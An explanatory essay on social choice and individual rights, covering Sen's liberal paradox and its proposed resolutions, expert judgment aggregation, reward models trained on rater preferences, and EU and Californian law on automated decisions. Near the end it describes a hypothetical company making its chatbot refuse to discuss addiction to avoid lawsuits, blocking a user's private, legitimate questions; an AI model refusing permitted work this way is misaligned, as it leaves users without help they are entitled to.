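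A minority that keeps losing votes isn't always disadvantaged. Suppose the five richest people in a town of 100 lose every vote on taxes. If the town required a two-thirds majority, they would need only 29 allies to block any tax rise. A proportional rule would entitle them to one decision in 20, which they might use to exempt themselves from tax.

Political scientists have made this objection to real institutions. Levitsky, in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, accepts that protections for powerful minorities may have helped countries become democratic, but argues that the healthiest democracies today empower majorities and limit them in only a few ways, such as by protecting fundamental rights. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) defends a similar position and objects to designs that let partisan minorities repeatedly block or govern electoral majorities.

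*Senate Countermajoritarianism* (Evans, 2024) examines US Senate votes from 1789 to 2022 whose results went against majority principles, and attributes them partly to every state having equal representation regardless of population. *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (Issacharoff and Pildes, 2024) describes a related danger in elections that a candidate can win without a majority. A faction that controls one party's nominations can end up governing everyone.

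The objection is strongest against vetoes, because a small group can use one on every decision. A proportional rule at least limits a group to influence in proportion to its size. But an aggregation rule that receives only votes can't distinguish five rich people who oppose a tax from five disabled people who want a ramp at the town hall. To treat them differently, its designers need information that the votes don't contain, such as what each group stands to lose and what power it has outside the vote.

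## Why do individual rights conflict with satisfying preferences?

Individual rights conflict with satisfying preferences because people have preferences about each other's lives as well as their own. If a woman has the right to choose what she reads, she can overrule neighbours who want to choose for her, and few people find that troubling. But in 1970 Amartya Sen proved that rights can also conflict with a preference that everybody shares. A rule that lets even two people each decide one personal matter can't always satisfy unanimous preferences.

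### Sen's theorem

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the complaint that majority decisions can be illiberal. Sen says that if someone wants pink walls at home, society should let her have them even if most people prefer white. He says the same about whether a person sleeps on her back or her belly.

In Sen's framework, each alternative is a complete description of society, down to the colour of everyone's walls, and each person ranks all the alternatives. A person is decisive over two alternatives if the collective ranking of those two always matches hers. Sen's theorem keeps two conditions from Arrow's theorem, unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition, and adds a third, minimal liberalism, which requires at least two people to each be decisive over at least one pair of alternatives.

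The rule must also find a best alternative in any finite set, one that no other alternative in the set beats. Sen proved that no rule can do this and meet all three conditions. Minimal liberalism requires far less than most people mean by liberty, since a rule can satisfy it by giving two people control of their own walls and giving nobody else any rights.

Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather make Prude read it.

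| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man is decisive over whether he reads the book or nobody does. Every alternative then loses to another:

- "Nobody reads it" loses to "Lewd reads it", because Lewd decides between those two and wants to read it.
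- "Prude reads it" loses to "nobody reads it", because Prude decides between those two and doesn't want to read it.
- "Lewd reads it" loses to "Prude reads it", because both men prefer that.

Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a lecture named after Sen's paper, divides the general proof into three cases. If two people are decisive over the same pair of alternatives, they can disagree about it. If their pairs have one alternative in common, they can have the same preferences as Prude and Lewd. If the pairs have nothing in common, suppose one person decides between X and Y and ranks the alternatives W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, while the other decides between Z and W and ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Their rights put X above Y and Z above W, and their unanimous preferences put W above X and Y above Z, which completes a cycle. Anyone else in the group can have either person's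 ranking, so these preferences remain unanimous.

Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's requires neither independence of irrelevant alternatives nor a fully transitive collective ranking. The Borda count avoids Arrow's result by violating independence, but it doesn't avoid Sen's. It gives "Prude reads it" three points, "nobody reads it" two and "Lewd reads it" one, so Prude has to read a book he has the right to refuse. Picking a winner without a collective ranking doesn't avoid Sen's result either because, as Geist explains, every option is ruled out by a right or a unanimous preference.

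Measuring how strongly people feel does not resolve the conflict. In his Nobel lecture, Sen argues that a person has a claim over her private life because it is hers, however intensely other people care about it. Even if Lewd enjoyed Prude's discomfort a hundred times more than Prude disliked reading the book, Prude would still have the right not to read it.

### Ignoring preferences about other people

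Since the theorem is proved, critics can only change one of its conditions or deny that it describes rights properly. One option is to ignore people's preferences about other people's lives. Lewd wants to read the book himself and Prude doesn't, so if only these preferences count, "Lewd reads it" satisfies both men and the cycle disappears.

The difficulty is deciding which preferences to ignore. Geist points out that Prude may be worried about how Lewd will treat people after reading the book, rather than merely nosy, and a group normally counts such worries. A ranking contains no reasons, so a rule that receives only rankings can't distinguish concern for possible victims from a wish to control someone else's life.

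Another version relies on people to restrain themselves. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes a solution by Sen and Kotaro Suzumura in which a liberal person asks the group to count only her preferences that are compatible with other people's choices about their own lives. One such person is enough in the book example. If Lewd stops pressing his preference for Prude to read the book, the group no longer counts that preference as unanimous, and Lewd reads the book himself. Both men would still rather Prude read it, so this solution deliberately leaves a shared preference unsatisfied.

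In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron would limit the rights instead. They prove that in every cycle of this kind, each person strongly objects to at least one decision that somebody else makes. A person strongly objects to a decision when she ranks the two alternatives in the opposite order, with at least one other alternative between them. If people may decide only when nobody strongly objects, the cycles disappear. Saari and Petron compare this restriction to laws against loud music.

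In the book example, however, both men lose their rights. Prude ranks "nobody reads it" two places above "Lewd reads it", and Lewd ranks "Prude reads it" two places above "nobody reads it". Nothing then stops the group from making Prude read the book. Saari and Petron note that removing one right would break the cycle, but someone would have to choose whose right to remove. Their test also makes a right depend on which other alternatives are available, so adding one between two others could turn a mild objection into a strong one and take away somebody's right.

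### Waiving and trading rights

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can give up their rights when using them would backfire. If Prude insists on his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. If Prude waives that right, "Lewd reads it" still ranks above "nobody reads it" because of Lewd's right, and "Prude reads it" still ranks above "Lewd reads it" because both men prefer it. Prude then reads the book, which he prefers to Lewd reading it.

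A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) describes this outcome as something the two men agree on, and contrasts that description with Sen's view that the outcome is illiberal. Much depends on whether they actually agreed. If Prude offers to read the book so that Lewd won't, he is using his freedom, and the conflict is gone. But a rule that receives only a preference profile has no information about whether Prude made such an offer. It would calculate that he ought to waive his right and then treat the right as waived, even though someone may prefer one outcome to another without agreeing to be forced into it.

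Real agreements also need enforcing. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so somebody would have to check that he finishes it. Gotoh and colleagues sharply criticize another proposal, in which people trade the rights they start with, and say it does not deserve to be called a libertarian solution.

### Rights that come before the ranking

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that rights shouldn't be part of a collective ranking. In his view, people first use their rights, which removes some options, and society then chooses among the rest. Prude's decision removes "Prude reads it" and Lewd's removes "nobody reads it". Only "Lewd reads it" remains, so society has nothing to rank and no cycle can arise.

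Both men still prefer an alternative that they can no longer have. Nozick can accept this because he applies the Pareto condition only to the remaining options. But someone must still decide which options a person may remove. The economist M. J. Farrell, who made a similar proposal, admitted that drawing this line would take "value judgements and political disputation, perhaps on a large scale" (quoted by Gotoh and colleagues).

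Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura developed Nozick's idea using game theory. They describe a right as a set of permitted actions, and the outcome depends on which actions people choose. Geist presents their main example, in which two people, here called Ann and Bob, each choose a white or a blue shirt. Ann wants the shirts to match, and Bob wants them to differ.

| | Ann's ranking | Bob's ranking |
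|---|---|---|
| Both wear white | 1 | 3 |
| Both wear blue | 2 | 4 |
| Ann wears blue, Bob white | 3 | 1 |
| Ann wears white, Bob blue | 4 | 2 |

Neither knows what the other will wear, and each wants to avoid their own worst outcome, so Ann wears blue and Bob wears white. Ann would have preferred both to wear white, which differs from the actual outcome only in the colour of her own shirt. If Sen's definition made her decisive over those two outcomes, it would imply that someone had violated her right, although she chose her shirt freely. If it made each person decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in that person's shirt, it would rule out all four outcomes even without the Pareto condition.

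This is a good reason to think that Sen's definition misses part of what a right is, but it doesn't remove the conflict with shared preferences. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book and may read it or not. Lewd will read his whatever Prude does, and Prude won't read his, yet both would prefer that Prude read and Lewd not. Saari and Petron quote Gaertner and his co-authors as saying that the problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights" that they can think of. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of it even in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom.

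In his Nobel lecture, Sen says he thinks a theory of liberty needs to include both being in charge of one's own choices and getting what one would choose in one's private life. Someone also has to decide which actions are permitted. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, imagine a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. If the railway company lets the smoker smoke without asking, he smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If he needs the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and both stay. The passengers' preferences are the same in both cases, so the company's rule determines the result.

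Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society first choose what people are permitted to do, by combining their views about procedures as well as outcomes. They identify conditions under which a democratic method can do this. But that method is itself an aggregation rule, so their proposal moves the problem from choosing what people read to choosing who may decide that.

### Choosing a code of rights

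John Stuart Mill held that a person's independence is "of right, absolute" in conduct that concerns only himself, and that individuals may combine with each other within the same limits (quoted in Jonathan Riley, *Rights to Liberty in Purely Private Matters*, 2008). Riley's reply to Sen, *Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code* (2006), builds on Mill. It applies the Pareto condition to the choice of a code of rights and to individual choices that comply with the code, but never uses it to override the code in a particular case.

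Prude and Lewd might both accept a code that lets adults choose their own books, because each will want its protection on other occasions. Lewd then reads the book, unless they make a deal that the code allows. Choosing a code seems to fit how rights work in practice better than making a separate calculation for every book. But if Prude wants a code that bans such books, they disagree about codes, and the Pareto condition doesn't rank either code above the other.

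Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, also includes people's actions and their liberty in the description of an outcome. "Prude reads the book because he chose to" then differs from "Prude reads it because the group made him". Lewd and Prude may both prefer the first to "Lewd reads it by choice" while one of them dislikes the second, in which case they don't unanimously prefer compulsion. This removes the conflict for some preferences but not all, since Prude might hate the thought of Lewd reading the book so much that he would welcome being forced to read it himself.

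These replies remove the cycle, but except for a real agreement between the two men, they mostly shift the conflict to a decision about which preferences count, which options are private, which actions to permit or which code to adopt. Sen doesn't claim to avoid such decisions. He thinks liberty and shared preferences limit each other, and that a group should set priorities between them, considering the trade-offs its members would accept.

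### Experts who decide propositions

Groups also let members who know more about a particular question decide it. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that this leads to the same conflict. In the paper's example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a critical threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half decides its own question, and the committee must also accept any view that all its members share.

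| | Emissions above the threshold? | If so, will there be warming? | Will there be warming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | yes | no | no |
| Experts on the effect of emissions | no | yes | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | no |

The committee's combined judgments are inconsistent, although each half's judgments are consistent. The contradiction comes from respecting expertise on two questions and unanimity on the third, whereas in the discursive dilemma it came from majority votes.

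Dietrich and List prove that no rule can always avoid this conflict if at least two people have such rights and the propositions are connected. Two propositions are connected if, after negating one, both or neither, they can't both be true alongside some other propositions on the list, even though each could be separately. Statements about how to rank alternatives are always connected, so Sen's theorem follows as a special case.

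The conflict disappears if at least one member defers to the others on questions that are theirs to decide. It also disappears if one member has no views that could clash with the others' decisions, provided the rights are consistent with each other and the group may leave some questions open. Giving people rights over unconnected matters also avoids the conflict, but Dietrich and List think this is rare in real decisions.

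Rights based on expertise need a different defence from rights based on liberty. To find out whether there will be warming, the committee should ask which procedure is more often correct. The experts may be so reliable on their own questions that everyone's shared view about warming is probably wrong. Accuracy can't justify making Prude read a book, because his right to refuse doesn't depend on how well he judges novels.

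### Do raters have a private sphere?

Mishra applies Sen's theorem to language models trained on human feedback. Two raters, A and B, rank three possible outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (output 1), that it isn't (output 2), and that its agenda is complicated and fits neither description (output 3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values put output 3 above 1 and output 2 above 3, and that this leads to a contradiction.

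In Mishra's example, individual rights don't conflict with the raters' preferences. The two claimed rights produce the order 2, 3, 1, which is consistent. The raters share only a preference for output 3 over 1, and this order respects it. The chatbot can therefore give output 2 without violating either right or the Pareto condition. Mishra also has rater B decide both comparisons, although the argument for the first is that rater A shouldn't have to reveal a political opinion. Even if A decides that comparison, there is no cycle.

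Those two rights would produce a cycle only if both raters preferred output 1 to output 2. Rater A already does. Rater B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, which would make the statement that the party is fascist her favorite. Mishra gives her the opposite opinion.

More basically, neither rater seems to have a right over these outputs. The chatbot's statement goes to other people and doesn't reveal what A or B thinks. A rater may have a right to keep her ratings confidential, but that right concerns how the developer handles her data. What the chatbot tells strangers about a political party is no more part of her private life than what a newspaper prints.

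Mishra's other example, a student who doesn't want to encounter language she considers racist, comes closer to a private matter. But it still doesn't follow, as the paper concludes, that any chatbot trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem shows only that every rule fails for at least one profile of preferences, which may not be the profile of the people who actually use a chatbot. The theorem also doesn't show that each of them will lose something.

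### What an assistant may tell an adult about herself

An adult's questions to an assistant about her own body clearly fall within a private sphere. Suppose Priya and Sara, who are unrelated, each have a serious illness and use the same assistant in private, so nobody else sees its answers. It can give either woman a blunt estimate of how long she is likely to live. Priya wants the estimate, and Sara doesn't.

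Each also cares more about whether the other gets an estimate than about whether she gets her own. Priya wants Sara to get one because she thinks Sara is hiding from the truth. Sara wants Priya not to get one because she thinks the news would crush Priya. The table shows the rankings of the four possible policies and their Borda points.

| Whom the assistant tells | Priya's ranking | Sara's ranking | Borda points |
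|---|---|---|---|
| Both women | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Only Sara | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Priya | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If each woman decides whether the assistant tells her the estimate, it tells only Priya. But both women prefer that it tell only Sara, so the Pareto condition rules out telling only Priya. The Borda count ranks telling only Sara first, even though Priya asked for the estimate and Sara doesn't want it, and ranks telling only Priya last, even though that policy respects both women's decisions. A reward model trained under ideal conditions on the women's comparisons of these four policies would produce the same ranking.

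The assistant could avoid this by asking each woman what she wants to know about herself and ignoring what she wants for the other. This would leave a preference they share unsatisfied, but few people would think the assistant should satisfy it. That suggests individual rights should take priority over the Pareto condition in a case this private.

The conflict arises only because each woman cares more about what the other hears than about what she hears herself. People may seldom feel that way about a stranger's medical questions, and Sen's theorem doesn't show how often they do. But annotators usually judge replies meant for someone else, so their answers mostly express preferences about other people's conversations. A developer who asks them whether the assistant should give blunt estimates learns what they want for patients in general, not what any particular patient wants to hear.

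Other cases are less clear. If Priya's illness were infectious or inherited, her estimate might matter to other people too. Geist notes that people have long disputed whether matters such as pornography and smoking marijuana are personal. An assistant that lets adults decide what they hear about their own lives therefore needs someone to decide which matters are personal, and the users' rankings don't contain that information.

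## How can rights limit a system that acts on inferred intentions?

Designers can protect rights by barring a system from deciding some matters, removing harmful options, restricting what the system may learn about people, or letting people challenge the result. Removing an option is the surest way to stop the system from choosing it, but designers can't foresee every harmful option, and some harm occurs before the system chooses anything. European law relies heavily on letting people challenge decisions, which works better for decisions about one person than for decisions that affect everyone.

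### Four places to put a right

Suppose a town library with 10,000 members sets its policies using software that infers members' wishes from their loans, searches and complaints. One member, Dana, has borrowed several books about addiction. The software predicts that 6,000 members would like the library to publish the names of people who borrow such books.

| Where the right applies | In the library | Main weakness |
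|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dana alone decides what she reads and who knows about it. | Someone has to decide what counts as private. |
| Options | The library deletes the list of names before the software compares policies. | Designers have to recognise harmful options in advance. |
| Inputs | The software ignores wishes to shame borrowers, or never estimates who has an addiction. | The list can still win for other reasons. |
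| Result | Dana can appeal, and the library takes the list down. | Her neighbours have already read it. |

Leaving private matters out of the decision resembles Nozick's reply to Sen's theorem. But few choices affect only one person. If the library has a single copy of a book, anyone else who wants it has to wait while Dana has it.

Deleting the list stops it from winning, however many members want it. But the library might still display which books are most popular on each street, and if Dana is the only member on her street, everyone will know what she reads.

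Restricting which preferences count has wide appeal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that some preferences are malicious, and that counting preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom. Harsanyi, who argued for adding up utilities, also wanted to exclude preferences that come from malice or envy.

But this doesn't guarantee that Dana is safe. Suppose 3,500 of the 6,000 want to shame borrowers, while 2,500 hope to start a support group. Without the hostile wishes, the list loses 4,000 to 2,500. But if only 1,000 members were hostile, it would still win 5,000 to 4,000. The software would also have to infer even more about members to work out why each one wants the list.

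Leaving out sensitive facts can fail too. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer who removes race from the data for a program that screens job applicants. The program's decisions are still racially biased, because names, addresses and schools correlate with race.

An appeal works best when the library can reverse its decision, as it could with a borrowing limit. Dana also has to find out about the decision in time to contest it. But appeals can catch violations nobody foresaw, so the library needs them even if it also removes options.

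### Limits and penalties

The library could instead keep the list as an option and subtract points for harming Dana. Suppose each of N members gains 0.01 points from the list, and the penalty is P. The software publishes the list if

0.01 × N > P, or N > 100P.

| Penalty | The list wins if it benefits more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 people |
| 1,000 | 100,000 people |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million people |

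With a penalty of 10, Dana would be safe in a library with 500 members but not in one with 10,000, while a limit protects her in both. Dworkin described rights as trumps over claims about general welfare, and Nozick as side-constraints, which restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Gabriel draws on both when he describes rights as individual claims that resist aggregation.

Because the number of people is finite, a large enough penalty can outweigh a small one-time gain to everyone. If eight billion people each gain 0.01, the total is 80 million, so a penalty of 100 million would protect Dana. But if they each gain 0.01 every day, the total passes 100 million on the second day. This calculation assumes that the software adds up gains. If it averages them, a fixed penalty of 1 outweighs an average gain of 0.01 in a population of any size, but not an average gain of 2.

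Penalties also allow a system to violate one person's rights to protect other people's. Gabriel argues that it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person to prevent violence, even if doing so is in society's interest. Suppose the violence would injure two people and every rights violation has the same penalty. A system that minimises total penalties will scapegoat the innocent person, while a side-constraint forbids it. Many people find the constraint harder to accept when the violence would kill thousands, and Nozick left open whether rights hold even then.

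Limits are also hard to build into systems that learn by maximising a reward. Gabriel notes that the most promising methods require developers to specify every constraint fully in advance, and that even then the system tends to respect the constraints only approximately. These methods usually cap average harm, which still allows harm in some cases. A separate filter that blocks prohibited options comes closer to a true limit, but it can fail to recognise a prohibited option.

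### When an option might violate a right

Suppose the library wants to publish a table of loans with the names removed, and there is a 0.1% chance that someone could use it to identify a borrower. If the library bans every option that carries any risk, it can hardly do anything. It couldn't even keep a record of loans, since a hacker might steal the record.

Multiplying the penalty by the probability creates the opposite problem by making the penalty too small. At a probability of 0.001, a penalty of 1,000 shrinks to 1, and the gains of 101 members outweigh it.

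The library could allow any option with a risk below 1%, but small risks add up. If it publishes 1,000 tables, each with an independent 0.1% risk, the chance that at least one identifies a borrower is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made the related objection in 2006 that a threshold can permit each of two actions while forbidding both together.

A better approach is to limit the total risk. Statisticians do something similar with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures and tracks the total loss of privacy. The library would set a limit on that loss, called a privacy budget. Each table would use up part of the budget, and the library would stop publishing when it ran out. The library would still have to weigh borrowers' privacy against the value of the statistics when setting the budget, but it could do this openly and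 in advance, and the software couldn't exceed the budget to publish a popular table.

The European Union chose a different solution for AI systems that produce fake sexual images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems intended to make such images of real people without their consent. It also bans other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A company doesn't violate the second ban merely because misuse is possible, but it can't justify missing safeguards by pointing to millions of satisfied users. The precautions must prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, so regulators must decide how much risk is acceptable.

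### What inference adds

Unlike an ordinary ballot, which records a choice someone made, the library's software can hold Dana to a wish she never expressed. If most people who borrow similar books would like to meet each other, it may predict that she won't mind appearing on the list. As with learned voter models, a correct prediction would not mean that she had consented.

A correct guess can also harm a member by exposing her. Suppose 100 of the library's 10,000 members have an addiction, and the software flags 90% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It flags 585 people, 495 of them wrongly. If the library sends them all a leaflet about treatment, it may offend or alarm the 495. The other 90 learn that the library has guessed their secret, and anyone who opens their post might learn the secret too.

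Better predictions would help the 495 but not the 90, and a perfect system would expose all 100 people. Religion and politics raise the same problem. If a system can accurately predict how people will vote, a secret ballot no longer keeps their opinions secret.

In these cases, the system can violate someone's privacy before it compares any options. Removing harmful options comes too late to prevent this, so the library also has to restrict what the software may infer.

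### European law on decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects concerning them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A prediction that someone would consent is not explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their own view and contest the decision.

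In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her which factors it used or how it weighted them, and it argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't. The court also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

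In a later case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, even though the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was good. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the ruling, she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. Giving her just an algorithm or formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

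If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU stressed that data protection isn't an absolute right and that courts must balance it against other rights. But any restriction must respect the "essence" of the right to data protection, and balancing can't justify refusing to tell the customer anything.

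Article 22 may change, but the existing version applies until a reform passes. The European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states no longer contained the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package of reforms in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

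### Sensitive inferences and banned systems

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and of data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The CJEU has applied this to data that reveal such information only indirectly. In 2022, it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because the name can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024, it ruled that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if the customer is only probably the patient.

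By the same reasoning, Dana's loans might count as health data. This would protect her, but almost any detailed record can be used to guess something about a person's health or politics. A strict reading could therefore bring a large share of recommender systems under Article 9.

Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has banned systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. It also bans most systems that infer emotions at work or school. These bans are limits rather than penalties, but they are narrow. They don't cover a system that infers Dana's political opinions from what she reads.

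Before using many of the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, public bodies and some private companies, including lenders, must assess the effects on fundamental rights. They have to identify the groups a system might affect and the likely harms, and state what they will do if something goes wrong. The assessment can reveal a problem early, but it doesn't give the affected groups a veto.

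The 2026 regulation postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Rules for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review explains. The rights assessment is one of these duties, so it should apply from then too. Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The new ban on fake sexual images takes effect on 2 December 2026.

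The regulation also lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Ted might need to do this, because without data on race he can't easily check whether his program discriminates.

California's approach puts more of the burden on individuals. Regulations that the state's privacy agency finalised in 2025 let businesses automate important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare, but from January 2027 businesses must notify people in advance, explain on request how the technology works, and in many cases let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. California's privacy statute is more explicit than the GDPR in treating inferences used to profile someone's preferences as personal information.

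### Do these rules cover a collective decision?

Suppose Sara takes a bus to get to hospital, and her town predicts how each of its 10,000 residents would vote on closing the route. The predicted vote is 5,300 to 4,700 in favour, so the software cancels the route automatically.

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The closure seems to meet all three conditions, since losing the bus affects Sara significantly. But the GDPR's preamble describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and the town evaluated a bus route. It did profile Sara to predict her vote, but that prediction didn't determine the result in the way a credit score determines whether someone gets a loan. Article 22 therefore fits this case poorly, though the question remains open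 because neither credit case concerned a collective decision.

The remedies fit this case even worse. Suppose the software wrongly predicted that Sara would vote for the closure. If she contests this and the town corrects her vote, the closure still passes, 5,299 to 4,701, and she loses the bus. If she gets an explanation of how different data about her would have changed the result, she learns only that it wouldn't have.

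Sara would learn more from information about the whole system, such as how often its predictions about disabled residents are wrong, which voting rule it applies and who chose the options. A fundamental rights assessment covers groups as well as individuals, but only for the uses listed in the AI Act, which probably don't include bus routes. She might have a better chance under discrimination law, or by asking a court to review the closure as it would review a vote by councillors.

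Language models raise the same difficulty. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse certain medical questions, the policy affects millions of users but isn't based on an evaluation of any one of them.

### Courts or majorities?

People who agree that rights should limit a system may disagree about what those rights are. Dworkin thought courts should have the final say. He argued that majority decisions deserve respect only in a community that treats all its members as equals, so a court that enforces this condition supports democracy. A majority that defines the minority's rights also judges its own case, while judges have to give reasons based on principle and don't need the votes of people who dislike the person claiming a right.

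The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that thoughtful people disagree about rights, for example over abortion or hate speech. Someone has to settle these disagreements, and courts also do it by majority vote. Waldron asks why a vote of five judges to four should override a decision by representatives whom every citizen has an equal say in electing. His argument assumes a working democracy in which most people take rights seriously. He accepts that it may not hold where a majority is prejudiced against a minority.

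In the library's case, Dworkin's view would let a court block the list of names even if voters had approved it in a referendum. On Waldron's view, elected legislators should decide how far the law protects borrowers' privacy, and judges should apply that law. The CJEU's two credit rulings don't clearly support either view, because the judges were interpreting a regulation that elected politicians had passed.

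Waldron's argument doesn't support letting the library's software define the right. He defends majorities because citizens and their representatives debate a question and then vote on it as equals. The 6,000 members who supposedly want the list have neither debated nor voted. When a system acts on inferred intentions, both views therefore require someone other than the system to set its limits.

### When a company writes the limits

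Companies often set the limits on AI systems themselves, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They have good reason to, because legislation is slow and general, while a developer knows its product and can block a newly discovered misuse within days. Customers who dislike the limits can also switch to a competitor.

Switching systems doesn't help people who are affected by a system they don't use. Korinek and Balwit imagine Mark, who builds a recommender system to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that the system is sharply increasing political polarisation but doesn't change it. The system does what its operator wants but harms the rest of society. If Mark also writes the system's limits, he has little reason to include one that would reduce engagement.

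Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate the standards for it, which should depend on its role. Even a company that consults the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, makes the final decision and can change the limits later without asking anyone.

The credit cases show why outsiders need the power to check a company's methods, since neither woman could have settled the matter by reading the company's own account of them. A published limit on an AI system needs similar scrutiny from someone who can inspect the system and order the company to change it.

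The law could set minimum protections and let companies add stricter limits, but these can also interfere with rights. A company might stop its chatbot from discussing addiction to avoid lawsuits. This would prevent some harmful answers, but it would also keep Dana from asking in private about something she doesn't want her neighbours to know. She could ask a court to review a public library's refusal to lend her a book, but if a chatbot refuses to answer, she can usually complain only to the company that wrote the rule.
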